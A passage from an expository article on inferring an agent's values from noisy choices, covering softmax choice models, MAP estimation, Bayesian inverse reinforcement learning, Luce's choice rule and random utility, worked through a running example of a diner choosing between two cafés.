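# Inferring preferences from noisy choices: softmax models and maximum a posteriori estimation

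## How an observer infers values from choices

Preference inference means working out what an agent values from what it does. Economists do this when they use car purchases to estimate how buyers weigh price against fuel costs. Psychologists study how children do it, for example when a child learns that somebody else likes broccoli. Computer scientists use it when they want a robot to learn a task from a person who can perform the task but cannot spell out its aims. In each case, an observer sees an agent's choices but not the values behind them. To infer those values, the observer has to assume a decision rule that links them to the agent's choices.

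People who face the same options on different days often choose differently, and the decision rule has to allow for that. The usual rule is softmax choice, under which an agent sometimes picks worse options but picks better ones more often. The observer combines this rule with a prior, meaning initial probabilities over what the agent might value, and commonly reports the values that are most probable given the agent's choices.

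### Ten lunches

A diner with two cafés within reach eats out on ten working days, choosing café A seven times and café B three times.

Suppose that each café has a fixed value to the diner, u_A and u_B, and that the diner always picks an option of highest value, a rule called strict maximisation. If the values differ, the diner goes to the higher-valued café every time, so a mixed record can arise only when the values are equal. The observer must therefore conclude that the diner is indifferent and that the seven-to-three split reflects only how the diner breaks ties. The observer would have to conclude the same from a record of ninety-nine visits to one.

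The same difficulty arises in empirical work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from econometrics and machine learning for inferring preferences from behaviour over time. It points out that the best plan in a standard decision problem almost always prescribes one action in each situation, whereas different people in the same observed situation typically act differently. A model of strict maximisers gives such data zero probability.

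### Softmax choice

Under softmax choice, the agent picks an option of value u with probability proportional to exp(βu), where exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. For the two cafés this gives

P(A) = exp(βu_A) / [exp(βu_A) + exp(βu_B)].

Dividing top and bottom by exp(βu_A) leaves a simpler expression. Write d for the value gap u_A − u_B, and σ for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. Then

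P(A) = σ(βd).

The diner's choices depend on the cafés' values only through the difference between them. Adding five units to both values leaves the diner's behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot infer from choices between the cafés how much the diner enjoys lunch as such.

The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the diner is equally likely to go to A or B. With a value gap of 0.85, the chance of going to A is 70 per cent at β = 1, about 93 per cent at β = 3 and 99.98 per cent at β = 10. Strict maximisation is the limit as β grows without bound. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write that limit as a set of constraints, in which each choice implies that the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. The seven lunches at A then imply u_A ≥ u_B and the three at B imply u_B ≥ u_A, so the two values must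 be equal.

Since β and d enter the formula only as a product, doubling β and halving d leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. From the café record alone, an observer cannot tell whether a diner has strong preferences and chooses erratically or has weak preferences and chooses consistently. The calculation below sets β = 1, which fixes the unit of value.

### From the record to an estimate

The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices, given a candidate value for d and a decision rule. Each visit to A has probability σ(d) and each visit to B has probability 1 − σ(d). If the lunches are independent of one another once d is fixed, the observer multiplies:

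L(d) = σ(d)^7 × [1 − σ(d)]^3.

For an indifferent diner, d = 0, this probability is 1 in 1,024. The logarithm of the likelihood is 7d − 10 ln(1 + e^d), and its slope is 7 − 10σ(d). The slope is zero where σ(d) = 0.7, the observed share of visits to A, so the likelihood is highest when the gap is d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At that gap, the record is a little more than twice as probable as it would be if the diner were indifferent.

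Ten lunches are not much evidence, but the observer may also have beliefs about diners in general. Suppose the observer thinks that gaps between nearby cafés are usually modest and equally likely to favour either one. A normal prior on d with mean 0 and variance 1 can express this belief. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior (the observer's probabilities after seeing the choices) is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The table shows this multiplication for five candidate gaps, with each figure relative to its value at d = 0.

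| Value gap d | Likelihood | Prior density | Likelihood × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.58 | 2.11 | 0.85 | 1.78 |
| 0.85 | 2.28 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The MAP estimate, short for maximum a posteriori, is the candidate with the highest posterior probability density. The logarithm of the normal prior contributes −d²/2, whose slope is −d, so the condition for the maximum becomes

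7 − 10σ(d) − d = 0.

The MAP estimate is about 0.58. The prior moved it towards zero from 0.85, and a different prior would have given a different estimate. At 0.58, the diner's chance of going to A on the next working day is 64 per cent, a little below the 70 per cent in the record.

The posterior gives a probability of about 86 per cent that the diner prefers A, so after ten lunches there is still about a 14 per cent chance that the diner prefers B. An observer who wants a single number can also report the posterior mean, which is the average of all candidate gaps weighted by their posterior probability. Here it is about 0.61, slightly above the MAP estimate, because the posterior extends further to the right of its peak than to the left.

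### Features, and the options the agent passed over

An observer usually wants to know why the diner prefers A, since only the reasons carry over to a third café. The standard approach is to describe each option by its features and treat its value as a weighted sum of them. The reward weights are how much each feature counts. Suppose café A scores 3 for food and charges 2 units of money, while café B scores 2 and charges 1.5. A diner with weight 1 on food and −1 on price values A at 1 and B at 0.5, a gap of 0.5. A diner with weight 0.5 on food and 0 on price has the same gap, so the observer cannot distinguish the two from the ten lunches. The observer needs choices among other cafés, where food and price vary in other combinations, or a prior that favours one pair of weights.

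*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) models how children infer other people's preferences, using the same softmax choice rule, values as sums of feature weights, and normal prior on the weights. One of the experiments it models, by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, shows how much the inference depends on what the agent could have chosen instead. Children aged three and four watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. Red discs made up all of the toys in the box for one group of children, half for another and 18 per cent for a third. The children then had two chances to pick the toy that the puppet liked. On average, they picked the red disc 0.96 times after the all-red box, 1.29 times after the half-red box and 1.67 times after the box with 18 per cent red discs.

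Softmax choice gives the same ordering. When every option is a red disc, the puppet takes red discs whatever its tastes, so the likelihood is the same for every possible preference and the observer learns nothing. When most of the toys are something else, five red discs in a row are improbable unless the puppet likes them. Lucas and colleagues' predictions came close to the children's averages, with a mean squared error of 0.008. The children leaned somewhat towards the red disc even after the all-red box, though not by a statistically significant margin. The fit improved when the model included an additional, unseen option, such as taking nothing.

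If café B was closed on the seven days when the diner went to A, those seven lunches are no evidence of which café the diner prefers, and the other three all suggest that they prefer B.

### Why the order of the lunches drops out

The likelihood above depends only on how many times the diner chose each option, seven for A and three for B. The order of the visits doesn't matter because, with fixed values and a fixed β, every visit to A contributes the same factor, and factors can be multiplied in any order. The estimate is therefore 0.58 whether the diner went to B on the first three days, the last three, or days scattered through the fortnight.

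Most people would not treat the three diaries alike. The first looks like the diary of somebody who tried B and found A better, the second like that of somebody who grew tired of A. Softmax choice with fixed values rules out both explanations in advance. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir state the assumption that the agent's way of choosing stays constant over time and does not respond to earlier actions or observations, and that the agent is not exploring. The choices are then independent, so their probabilities can simply be multiplied. If choices instead vary because the person is exploring or likes variety, the assumption is false and the order of the lunches is evidence.

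### Choices with later consequences

In a sequential problem, a choice can affect which options are available later, as when today's lunch might change what is on offer tomorrow. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in such a problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour given a known reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem for machine learning, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal.

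The standard framework, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from each state to the next given the action, and a reward function. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The reward for each step is again a weighted sum of features. But the agent compares actions by their long-run value, or Q-value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards. The softmax model still applies, with Q replacing u, so in state s the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)).

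Suppose café B introduces a loyalty card that earns a stamp with each paid lunch, and one stamp buys the next lunch there. The model then has two states, with and without a stamp. For the diner with weight 1 on food and −1 on price, a lunch at A is worth 1, a paid lunch at B 0.5 and a free lunch at B 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to alternate paid and free lunches at B. Without a stamp, the Q-value is about 12.11 for going to B and 11.89 for going to A. With this gap of 0.21 and β = 1, the diner chooses B 55 per cent of the time, even though a paid lunch there is worth half as much as lunch at A. An observer who ignored the card would infer a slight preference for B's ordinary lunch, but the same behaviour fits a clear preference for A's once the model includes the card.

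Ramachandran and Amir brought softmax choice into inverse reinforcement learning in this form. Their likelihood is a product over the observed pairs of state and action, so the order of the pairs still makes no difference once the observer knows the state in which the agent made each choice. They wanted a whole posterior over reward functions because behaviour is usually consistent with more than one. In their opening example, an action leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward in any of the three would explain why the agent keeps taking that action.

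Inferring the reward weights takes a lot of computation because Q-values depend on the best plan, which in turn depends on the reward. In principle, the observer must solve the decision problem again for every candidate set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method moves through the candidates in small steps and keeps the current best plan until a step makes some other action better. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the usual final estimate as either the posterior mean, found by averaging the sampled weights, or the MAP estimate.

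Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated agent. One was a learner stopped shortly before it reached the best plan, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the plans based on them performed better. Neither agent was designed to choose by softmax, so the softmax rule worked for at least these two kinds of imperfection. However, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from that rule, because the new method also averaged over many reward functions while the older one returned a single answer.

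The observer must also make an assumption about the agent's future choices. Ramachandran and Amir compute Q as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. In the version that Rawat and Rust trace through economics, the value of reaching a state is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), a smoothed maximum over the actions available there, which accounts for noise in the agent's later choices. The two versions converge as β grows.

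### Where the rule came from and why AI researchers took it up

The classic derivation of the softmax rule comes from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who based it in 1959 on an assumption about choice probabilities. Under his Choice Axiom, the probability of picking A from a large set equals the probability that the pick falls within a smaller set within it that contains A, times the probability of picking A from that smaller set alone. He also assumed that in any pair each option has some chance of being picked. He then proved that the probabilities must take the softmax form for some assignment of numbers to options. It also follows that the odds of choosing one café over another stay the same when a third one opens, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

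In Luce's notation, each option has a positive strength v, and the agent picks it with probability v divided by the sum of all the strengths. Strengths of 7 and 3 reproduce the lunch record. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that setting u = ln v turns this rule into the logit model of economics, and that neuroscientists and psychologists fit data with the same formula under the name softmax. Their main theorem identifies which data could contradict the rule. Choices from a single pair cannot contradict it, because some value gap fits any split between A and B. Adding a third café makes the rule testable. If the diner favours A over B by seven to three, and B over C by six to four, then the odds of A over C must be 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 78 per cent.

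Looking back on the axiom in 1977, Luce thought its greatest strength might be as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) made that remark precise in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. They kept the Choice Axiom but dropped the condition that every option has some chance of being chosen. The resulting agent first narrows the options down to the best ones, as a strict maximiser would, and then picks among the tied ones by Luce's rule. The diner's record therefore fits both unequal values with softmax choice and equal values with a seven-to-three habit of breaking ties, so treating the numbers in Luce's formula as values is the observer's decision.

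Daniel McFadden brought the logit model into the econometrics of single choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequential ones in 1987. In AI, the need to infer preferences arose because it is hard to write down what people want. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave the example of driving, in which people trade off many considerations in ways that are hard to state exactly. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, observe that experts can often demonstrate a task they could not program. An inferred reward function, unlike a copy of the demonstration, also applies in new situations, for instance after the surroundings have changed. Rawat and Rust cite a project on Google Maps data that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved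 the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Human demonstrators make mistakes. Under strict maximisation, a single mistake can rule out the true reward function, while a softmax model only makes that function somewhat less probable. The softmax model also applies to much more than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice between the robot stopping now and carrying on, and they use the same two-option formula as in the café example. The model also covers comparisons, physical corrections and spoken instructions, provided the observer correctly guesses which options the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this guess can be wrong, which makes the inference less accurate.

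Softmax choice, usually called Boltzmann rationality in AI, is still standard. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adopts it as "the standard Boltzmann rationality model". But Cavagnaro and a co-author complain that researchers with detailed theories of preference typically add softmax, or the closely related probit, with little or no discussion of why choices should vary in that way. Those researchers then treat the variability as a nuisance and don't ask why the diner went to café B at all.

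## Variation as error: the agent aims for the best and sometimes misses

The simplest explanation of the café record is that the diner prefers A and means to go there every day, but mistakenly goes elsewhere on three days out of ten. Perhaps the diner was distracted or misread a menu. On this view, the diner has fixed values, just as a strict maximiser does, and the variation comes from mistakes in acting on them. Economists call such mistakes response error. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes a person who has a true utility function but sometimes gives answers that depart from it, and identifies the two-option softmax rule as the most widely used model of such errors.

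### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

People who judge which of two sounds is louder, or which of two lines is longer, make more mistakes and take more time when the two are more similar. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, tested whether the same holds for choices about money. Each decision had an objectively correct answer, whatever the person's attitude to risk, so a wrong choice could only be a mistake. Error rates and response times both rose gradually as the expected values of the options came closer together. Knowing the right answers in advance matters because a researcher who instead estimates people's values from their choices, using a method that assumes errors become rarer as the difference in value grows, is likely to find that pattern in the same choices whether or not it is there.

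In the softmax model, an agent errs less often as the gap in value between two options grows. At β = 1, it picks the worse option 48 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1, 27 per cent when it is 1, 5 per cent when it is 3 and 0.7 per cent when it is 5.

Jeon and colleagues explain why the formula should be exponential. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for something good enough. In their version, the agent's average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount. Many patterns of choice meet that condition. Suppose three cafés have values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a diner loses 0.25 per lunch on average. The diner might split lunches evenly between the best café and the second best, or go to the worst one day in four and to the best otherwise. To avoid assuming anything beyond the average loss, Jeon and colleagues take the distribution with the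 highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed that this distribution is always softmax. In this example, the diner goes to the three cafés 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent of the time, with β at about 1.67. A larger average loss gives a lower β.

This argument concerns what an observer should assume and gives no evidence of how people err. It also changes Simon's idea, since his satisficer accepts any option above a threshold, whereas in this derivation only the average has to reach it.

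### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

Ramachandran and Amir turned this view of error into a method for sequential problems. They assumed that the agent tries to maximise its total reward without exploring, and that its policy (its way of choosing in each state) stays the same over time. These assumptions allow the observer to treat every departure from the best action as a mistake that is independent of the others.

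They apply the softmax rule to Q*, the Q-value that assumes perfect choices from the next step on. For a candidate reward function R, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a, R)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the actions available in s. Their α is the rationality parameter β under another name. They describe it as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose actions of high value. The observer multiplies these probabilities over the record, and the result by a prior, as in the café calculation.

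The café's loyalty card lets the observer tell apart two diners who could not be distinguished by their ordinary lunches. One diner puts a weight of 1 on food and −1 on price, and the other puts 0.5 on food and 0 on price. With the card, the price-conscious diner does best by collecting stamps at B, while the diner who ignores prices still does best at A. Suppose the observer sees a paid lunch at B, then the free lunch there, then a lunch at A. The calculation below applies the steps to these choices, with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

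| Observed lunch | Q* of B minus Q* of A, price-conscious diner | Probability of the choice | Q* of B minus Q* of A, diner who ignores prices | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, without a stamp | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| B, with a stamp | 0.29 | 0.57 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| A, without a stamp | 0.21 | 0.45 | −0.50 | 0.62 |
| All three | | 0.141 | | 0.089 |

The three lunches favour the price-conscious diner by about 1.6 to 1, but at α = 5 they do so by about 29 to 1. An observer who expects the agent to make fewer errors draws a stronger conclusion from each choice.

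The observer has to compute the normaliser Z separately for each candidate R, because Z depends on R under softmax choice. Ramachandran and Amir write the posterior with a single constant in place of all the separate normalisers, and note that their sampling method needs only the ratio between two candidates, but Z does not cancel from that ratio. Without Z, the likelihood of the ten lunches would be proportional to exp(7u_A + 3u_B), which grows whenever both values grow, so the best explanation of any record would be that the diner values every café extremely highly.

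In their test on random problems, they used a Q-learning agent and stopped its training before it reached the best policy. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's Q-value and corrects it as rewards come in. An agent like this errs where its estimates are still in the wrong order. That is most likely where the true Q-values are close, so most of its mistakes should lose little reward, much as in softmax choice. But an agent that acts on frozen estimates repeats the same mistake each time it returns to the same state, while the likelihood treats each repetition as an independent error.

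The method outperformed Ng and Russell's algorithm even though the rewards came from a normal distribution and the observer started from a uniform prior. In a problem with 16 states, the sampled posterior lay very close to the set of generated rewards that led to the same behaviour. But both simulated agents were close to the best policy, so the results may not hold for agents that make larger errors.

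### What mistakes reveal

A strict maximiser who slightly prefers A and one who cannot stand B both eat at A every day. The observer learns the order of the two cafés and nothing about the distance between them. A diner who makes mistakes gives away more, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on their cost. If the diner chooses A with probability p, then turning the softmax formula around gives the value gap:

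d = (1/β) ln[p / (1 − p)].

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, made this point into a theorem, their Proposition 2. They measure how informative an agent is by the mutual information between its policy and its reward, which is the amount by which knowing the policy reduces an observer's uncertainty about the reward. Their proof uses a single state with two actions. The first action pays a whole number between 1 and n, which the observer doesn't know, and the second pays nothing. A perfectly rational agent takes the first action whatever the number is, so its policy carries no information about it. A softmax agent takes the first action with probability σ(βθ), where θ is the number. With four possible rewards and β = 1, these probabilities are:

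| Reward of the first action | Rational agent takes it | Softmax agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.2% |

Each reward produces a different probability, so the softmax policy identifies the reward exactly. Increasing n can make the difference in information between the two agents arbitrarily large.

The size of a preference matters when circumstances change. In another of Chan and colleagues' constructions, an agent that could once collect θ for certain faces new odds. In one version, the agent can decline a gamble and get nothing, or accept it and gain θ two times in seven but lose 1 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if θ is at least 3, but not if it is 1 or 2. An observer who had watched a perfect maximiser under the old conditions could not tell whether to recommend the gamble.

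The theorem assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including the exact choice probabilities. An observer with a finite record can only estimate those probabilities, and for large rewards the record must be very long. At β = 1, the agent errs about once in 8,100 choices when θ is 9 and once in 22,000 when θ is 10. The advantage appears in shorter records when the stakes are moderate. Chan and colleagues simulated agents on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. After 30 observed steps, an observer who knew the decision rule inferred the reward better from a softmax agent with β = 10 than from a perfectly rational one. Extreme settings tended to make inference worse, and at β = 0 the choices carry no information about the reward.

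All of this depends on people making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the diner went to the wrong café on a fixed 30 per cent of days whatever was at stake, we could again infer only which café the diner prefers. Some evidence suggests that errors do not depend on the stakes. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) tested whether people's choices between pairs of budgets met simple consistency conditions. In one test, 88 per cent of the answers did. The rest did not cluster where the two budgets were close, and the researchers concluded that errors unrelated to closeness were the more natural description.

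*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found that how often people err depends on how hard the options are to compare, as well as on how much they differ in value. In one of its experiments, the researchers set the value of every option so they could hold the value difference constant. People still chose less consistently when the options were less alike, and so harder to compare.

### A strong preference or a steady hand

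Even if errors follow the softmax rule exactly, the observer has to know β to infer values from choice frequencies, because the probabilities in a single-step choice depend only on the product of β and the difference in value between the options.

The café estimate used β = 1. For any other β, the condition for the MAP estimate, with the same normal prior, becomes

β[7 − 10σ(βd)] − d = 0.

| Assumed β | Gap that best fits the record alone | MAP estimate of the gap | Chance of A next time, at the MAP estimate |
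|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.47 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.62 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 69% |

With β = 2, the MAP estimate falls from 0.58 to about 0.38. The ten lunches are not evidence for one row of the table over another, since every gap in the second column makes the record equally probable. The MAP estimates do not halve each time β doubles, because the prior puts most of its probability on gaps of around 1 or less, which sets a scale that the record alone does not. When β is very low, the observer treats the lunches as close to random, so the estimate stays near the prior's centre of zero.

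The difficulty remains for longer problems in Ramachandran and Amir's model. They point out that multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies every Q-value by the same constant. Dividing α by that constant then leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Halving all the reward weights doesn't change the ratios between them, so the observer can still work out how much more the diner would pay for better food. But when comparing two diners, or the same diner on two kinds of occasion, the observer can mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in how much they care.

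How long people take to decide could provide part of the missing information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion process, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. A running tally starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the value gap, with random jitter. The person chooses when the tally reaches a barrier at +½ or −½, and makes a mistake when the jitter carries the tally to the wrong barrier first. The choice probabilities match softmax with β = 1, and moving the barriers further apart raises β.

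Suppose one diner has a gap of 0.85 and barriers at ±0.5, and another has a gap of 0.42 and barriers at ±1. Both choose A 70 per cent of the time, but the second takes four times as long on average. Dividing the average finishing point of the tally by the average time gives each diner's gap.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that earlier work using both choices and response times needed substantially less data to learn preferences than work using choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that response times often correlate with the value differences that models infer from choices. But response times distinguish strong preferences from weak ones only if the tally always drifts at the same speed for a given value difference. Otherwise, a tired diner whose tally drifts slowly could appear to have a weak preference.

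### The spelling mistake and the medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that choice frequencies can be a very poor measure of how much a difference matters. They consider two pairs of answers from a language model. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. The better answer wins nearly every comparison in both pairs, so a softmax model assigns the two improvements about the same value and gives no reason to fix the medical advice before the spelling.

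Part of the problem is that frequencies near 100 per cent are hard to measure. At β = 1, the worse answer is chosen about once in 150 comparisons if the gap is 5 and about once in 22,000 if it is 10, so a hundred comparisons could hardly distinguish the two. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets typically compare any given pair only once. A model that describes answers by shared features can pool evidence across pairs, but it still needs some pairs on which people disagree.

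More data would not remove the other part. People catch an obvious spelling mistake because it is easy to see, however little they care about spelling. Defenders of softmax can assign the spelling pair a higher β, but then a single β no longer works for all comparisons. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) makes explicit the underlying assumption that the difference in utility between two options represents the strength of the preference, and that its absolute size also represents how easy the options are to compare. In the spelling example, the comparison is easy even though the preference is slight.

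Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method can always find the most preferred language model from labels that, like the choices of Chan and colleagues' rational agent, contain no errors and show only order. The spelling example is a separate argument against using the frequency of errors to infer how much better one answer is than another.

Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with a squared error 56 per cent lower than a model trained on choices alone. The amounts therefore contain information that the choices do not. But the comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict, and the labellers never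 had to pay.

Another response is to keep the softmax rule and let β vary. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) modifies a common method of training language models on comparisons, which uses the same β for every comparison. It replaces that fixed β with a distribution estimated during training. This raised a measure of overall alignment with people's preferences by 11.2 points on one small model, Pythia-2.8B. The distribution describes how much β varies across the data, but it does not identify which comparisons were merely easy.

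### Measuring β on tasks with known rewards

Jeon and colleagues' framework allows a different β for each kind of feedback. They call a piece of behaviour a reward-rational choice if the observer can specify the options the person had and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. When somebody pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push corresponds to a path that bends to accommodate it. An instruction not to go into the water is literally consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. The model captures this by comparing the instruction with the alternatives. Softmax then gives a likelihood for each piece of feedback, and the observer multiplies these likelihoods together.

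Researchers have usually fixed β at 1 or some other value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) propose measuring it instead in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They give a person a known reward function, ask for feedback that serves that function, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. In the café case, an experimenter could tell the diner to score as many points as possible, with one point for A and none for B. If the diner picks A 73 per cent of the time, β is about 1.

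They tested the method in a simulated grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depends on which colours the agent steps on. Simulated people gave three types of feedback by softmax choice: demonstrations of a route, comparisons of two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot. The observer therefore knew the correct decision rule but not the value of β. For each type of feedback, the observer fitted β to five responses on each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. The fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average. When feedback was very noisy, using the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1, and about as good as using the true value.

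A default that was too low, by contrast, did little harm to the resulting behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions.

1. If the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes.
2. The observer becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. With a uniform prior, β = 0 leaves the posterior uniform, while a very large β leaves only rewards under which the chosen option was the best.
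3. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that costs Δ, it is at most exp(−βΔ).

The first proposition is too strong. A diner with a value gap of 1 who never errs goes to A every day, but a gap of 2 makes that record more probable at any positive β. A weaker claim is true and supports the same conclusion. If the chosen option is the best of n, the model gives it a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward, however low the assumed β. A correct choice therefore never looks like strong evidence against the true reward when the assumed β is low, but a single mistake can look decisive when it is high.

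Suppose, for example, that the diner prefers A by 1 and chooses with a true β of 1, and that the observer considers only two equally likely possibilities, a gap of 1 in favour of A or of B. After a single lunch, the probability the observer gives to the true preference depends on the β the observer assumes. The last column gives the average log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the diner's correct and mistaken choices. Lower is better, and an observer who ignored the lunch would score 0.69.

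| Assumed β | Belief in the truth after a lunch at A | Belief in the truth after a lunch at B | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.35 |

An observer who assumes a β five times too low learns much less from the diner's choices than they could, but still does better than by ignoring them. If the assumed β is five times too high, the observer does worse than by ignoring the choices, because the diner goes to B on 27 per cent of days and the observer is almost convinced of the wrong answer each time. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise choosing a low value when there is no good estimate of β.

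That advice applies more to interpreting feedback than to choosing which feedback to ask for. In one of their simulations, the person was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons. Using the correct values when choosing which feedback to ask for made a large difference.

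The best question depends on β even when β is the same for every type of feedback. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught a robot the most at first and that comparisons became more useful later, but in that experiment they treated all feedback as free of error. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low. A person giving a demonstration chooses among many routes, and a noisy person will often choose one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison can limit the choice to two routes whose differences are informative about the reward.

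They also tried the method on seven people, who used slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the observer learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. In further simulations with systematically biased feedback, fitting β helped with some biases but not others.

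The method partly assumes the scale of values. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their reward functions the same size, so the observer had to infer only the relative weights of the colours. A diner who cares intensely about lunch may also choose more carefully than the same diner collecting an experimenter's points, and the β from one task would be wrong for the other. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that people may not readily adopt an assigned reward. Assigning the reward does at least let an experimenter recognise a mistake. The observer has no such check on the three lunches at B, which the diner may have chosen for good reasons the observer could not see.

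## Variation as what the observer cannot see

Suppose café B is closer to the office and it rained on the three days the diner went to B. The diner then picked the better café on all ten days, and the choices look erratic only to an observer who doesn't know about the weather. On this view, the agent may always maximise utility, and the probabilities in the softmax formula describe the observer's ignorance.

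### Random utility

Economists call this random utility. On a given day, café A is worth V_A + ε_A to the diner and café B is worth V_B + ε_B. V is the part of the value that the observer can model, and ε is everything else, such as the rain, the daily special or a colleague's invitation. The diner knows both totals and picks the higher one. The observer knows only how ε varies from day to day, so can only calculate the probability that the diner picks A, which is the probability that ε_B − ε_A is less than the value gap d = V_A − V_B.

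In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in which the hidden parts follow a normal distribution. As McFadden explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), this gives P(A) = Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of ε_B − ε_A. Statisticians call this the probit model.

Softmax choice follows if the hidden parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). To see why, fix ε_A at some number x. The diner then goes to A if ε_B is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−x−d)). Averaging over all values of x, each weighted by its density e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), gives

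P(A) = ∫ e^(−x) exp[−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−d))] dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp[−t(1 + e^(−d))] from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d). Every further café adds one more exponential inside the bracket, and the result is the softmax formula for any number of options. McFadden also proved the converse. If the hidden parts are independent and share one distribution, only this distribution produces softmax. (He calls it the Weibull, a name that now usually belongs to a different curve.)

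Dividing the hidden parts by the rationality parameter β puts β into the formula, so a high β here means that the observer is missing little. If the observer starts to record the weather, the fitted β should rise, even though the diner is no more rational than before.

Normal and Gumbel noise are hard to tell apart in ordinary choices. If the difference in noise has the same standard deviation in both models, then at a gap of 0.85 the diner picks A 68 per cent of the time under normal noise and 70 per cent under Gumbel noise. The models differ much more over very surprising choices. At a gap of 8, the diner picks the worse café about once in 3,000 lunches under Gumbel noise and once in 190,000 under normal noise, so a single odd choice counts far more heavily against a candidate set of values in the normal model. Gumbel noise is popular largely because it is convenient. With more than two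 options, the normal model has no simple formula, and in 1976 McFadden thought it impractical for more than four.

### The same record, opposite advice

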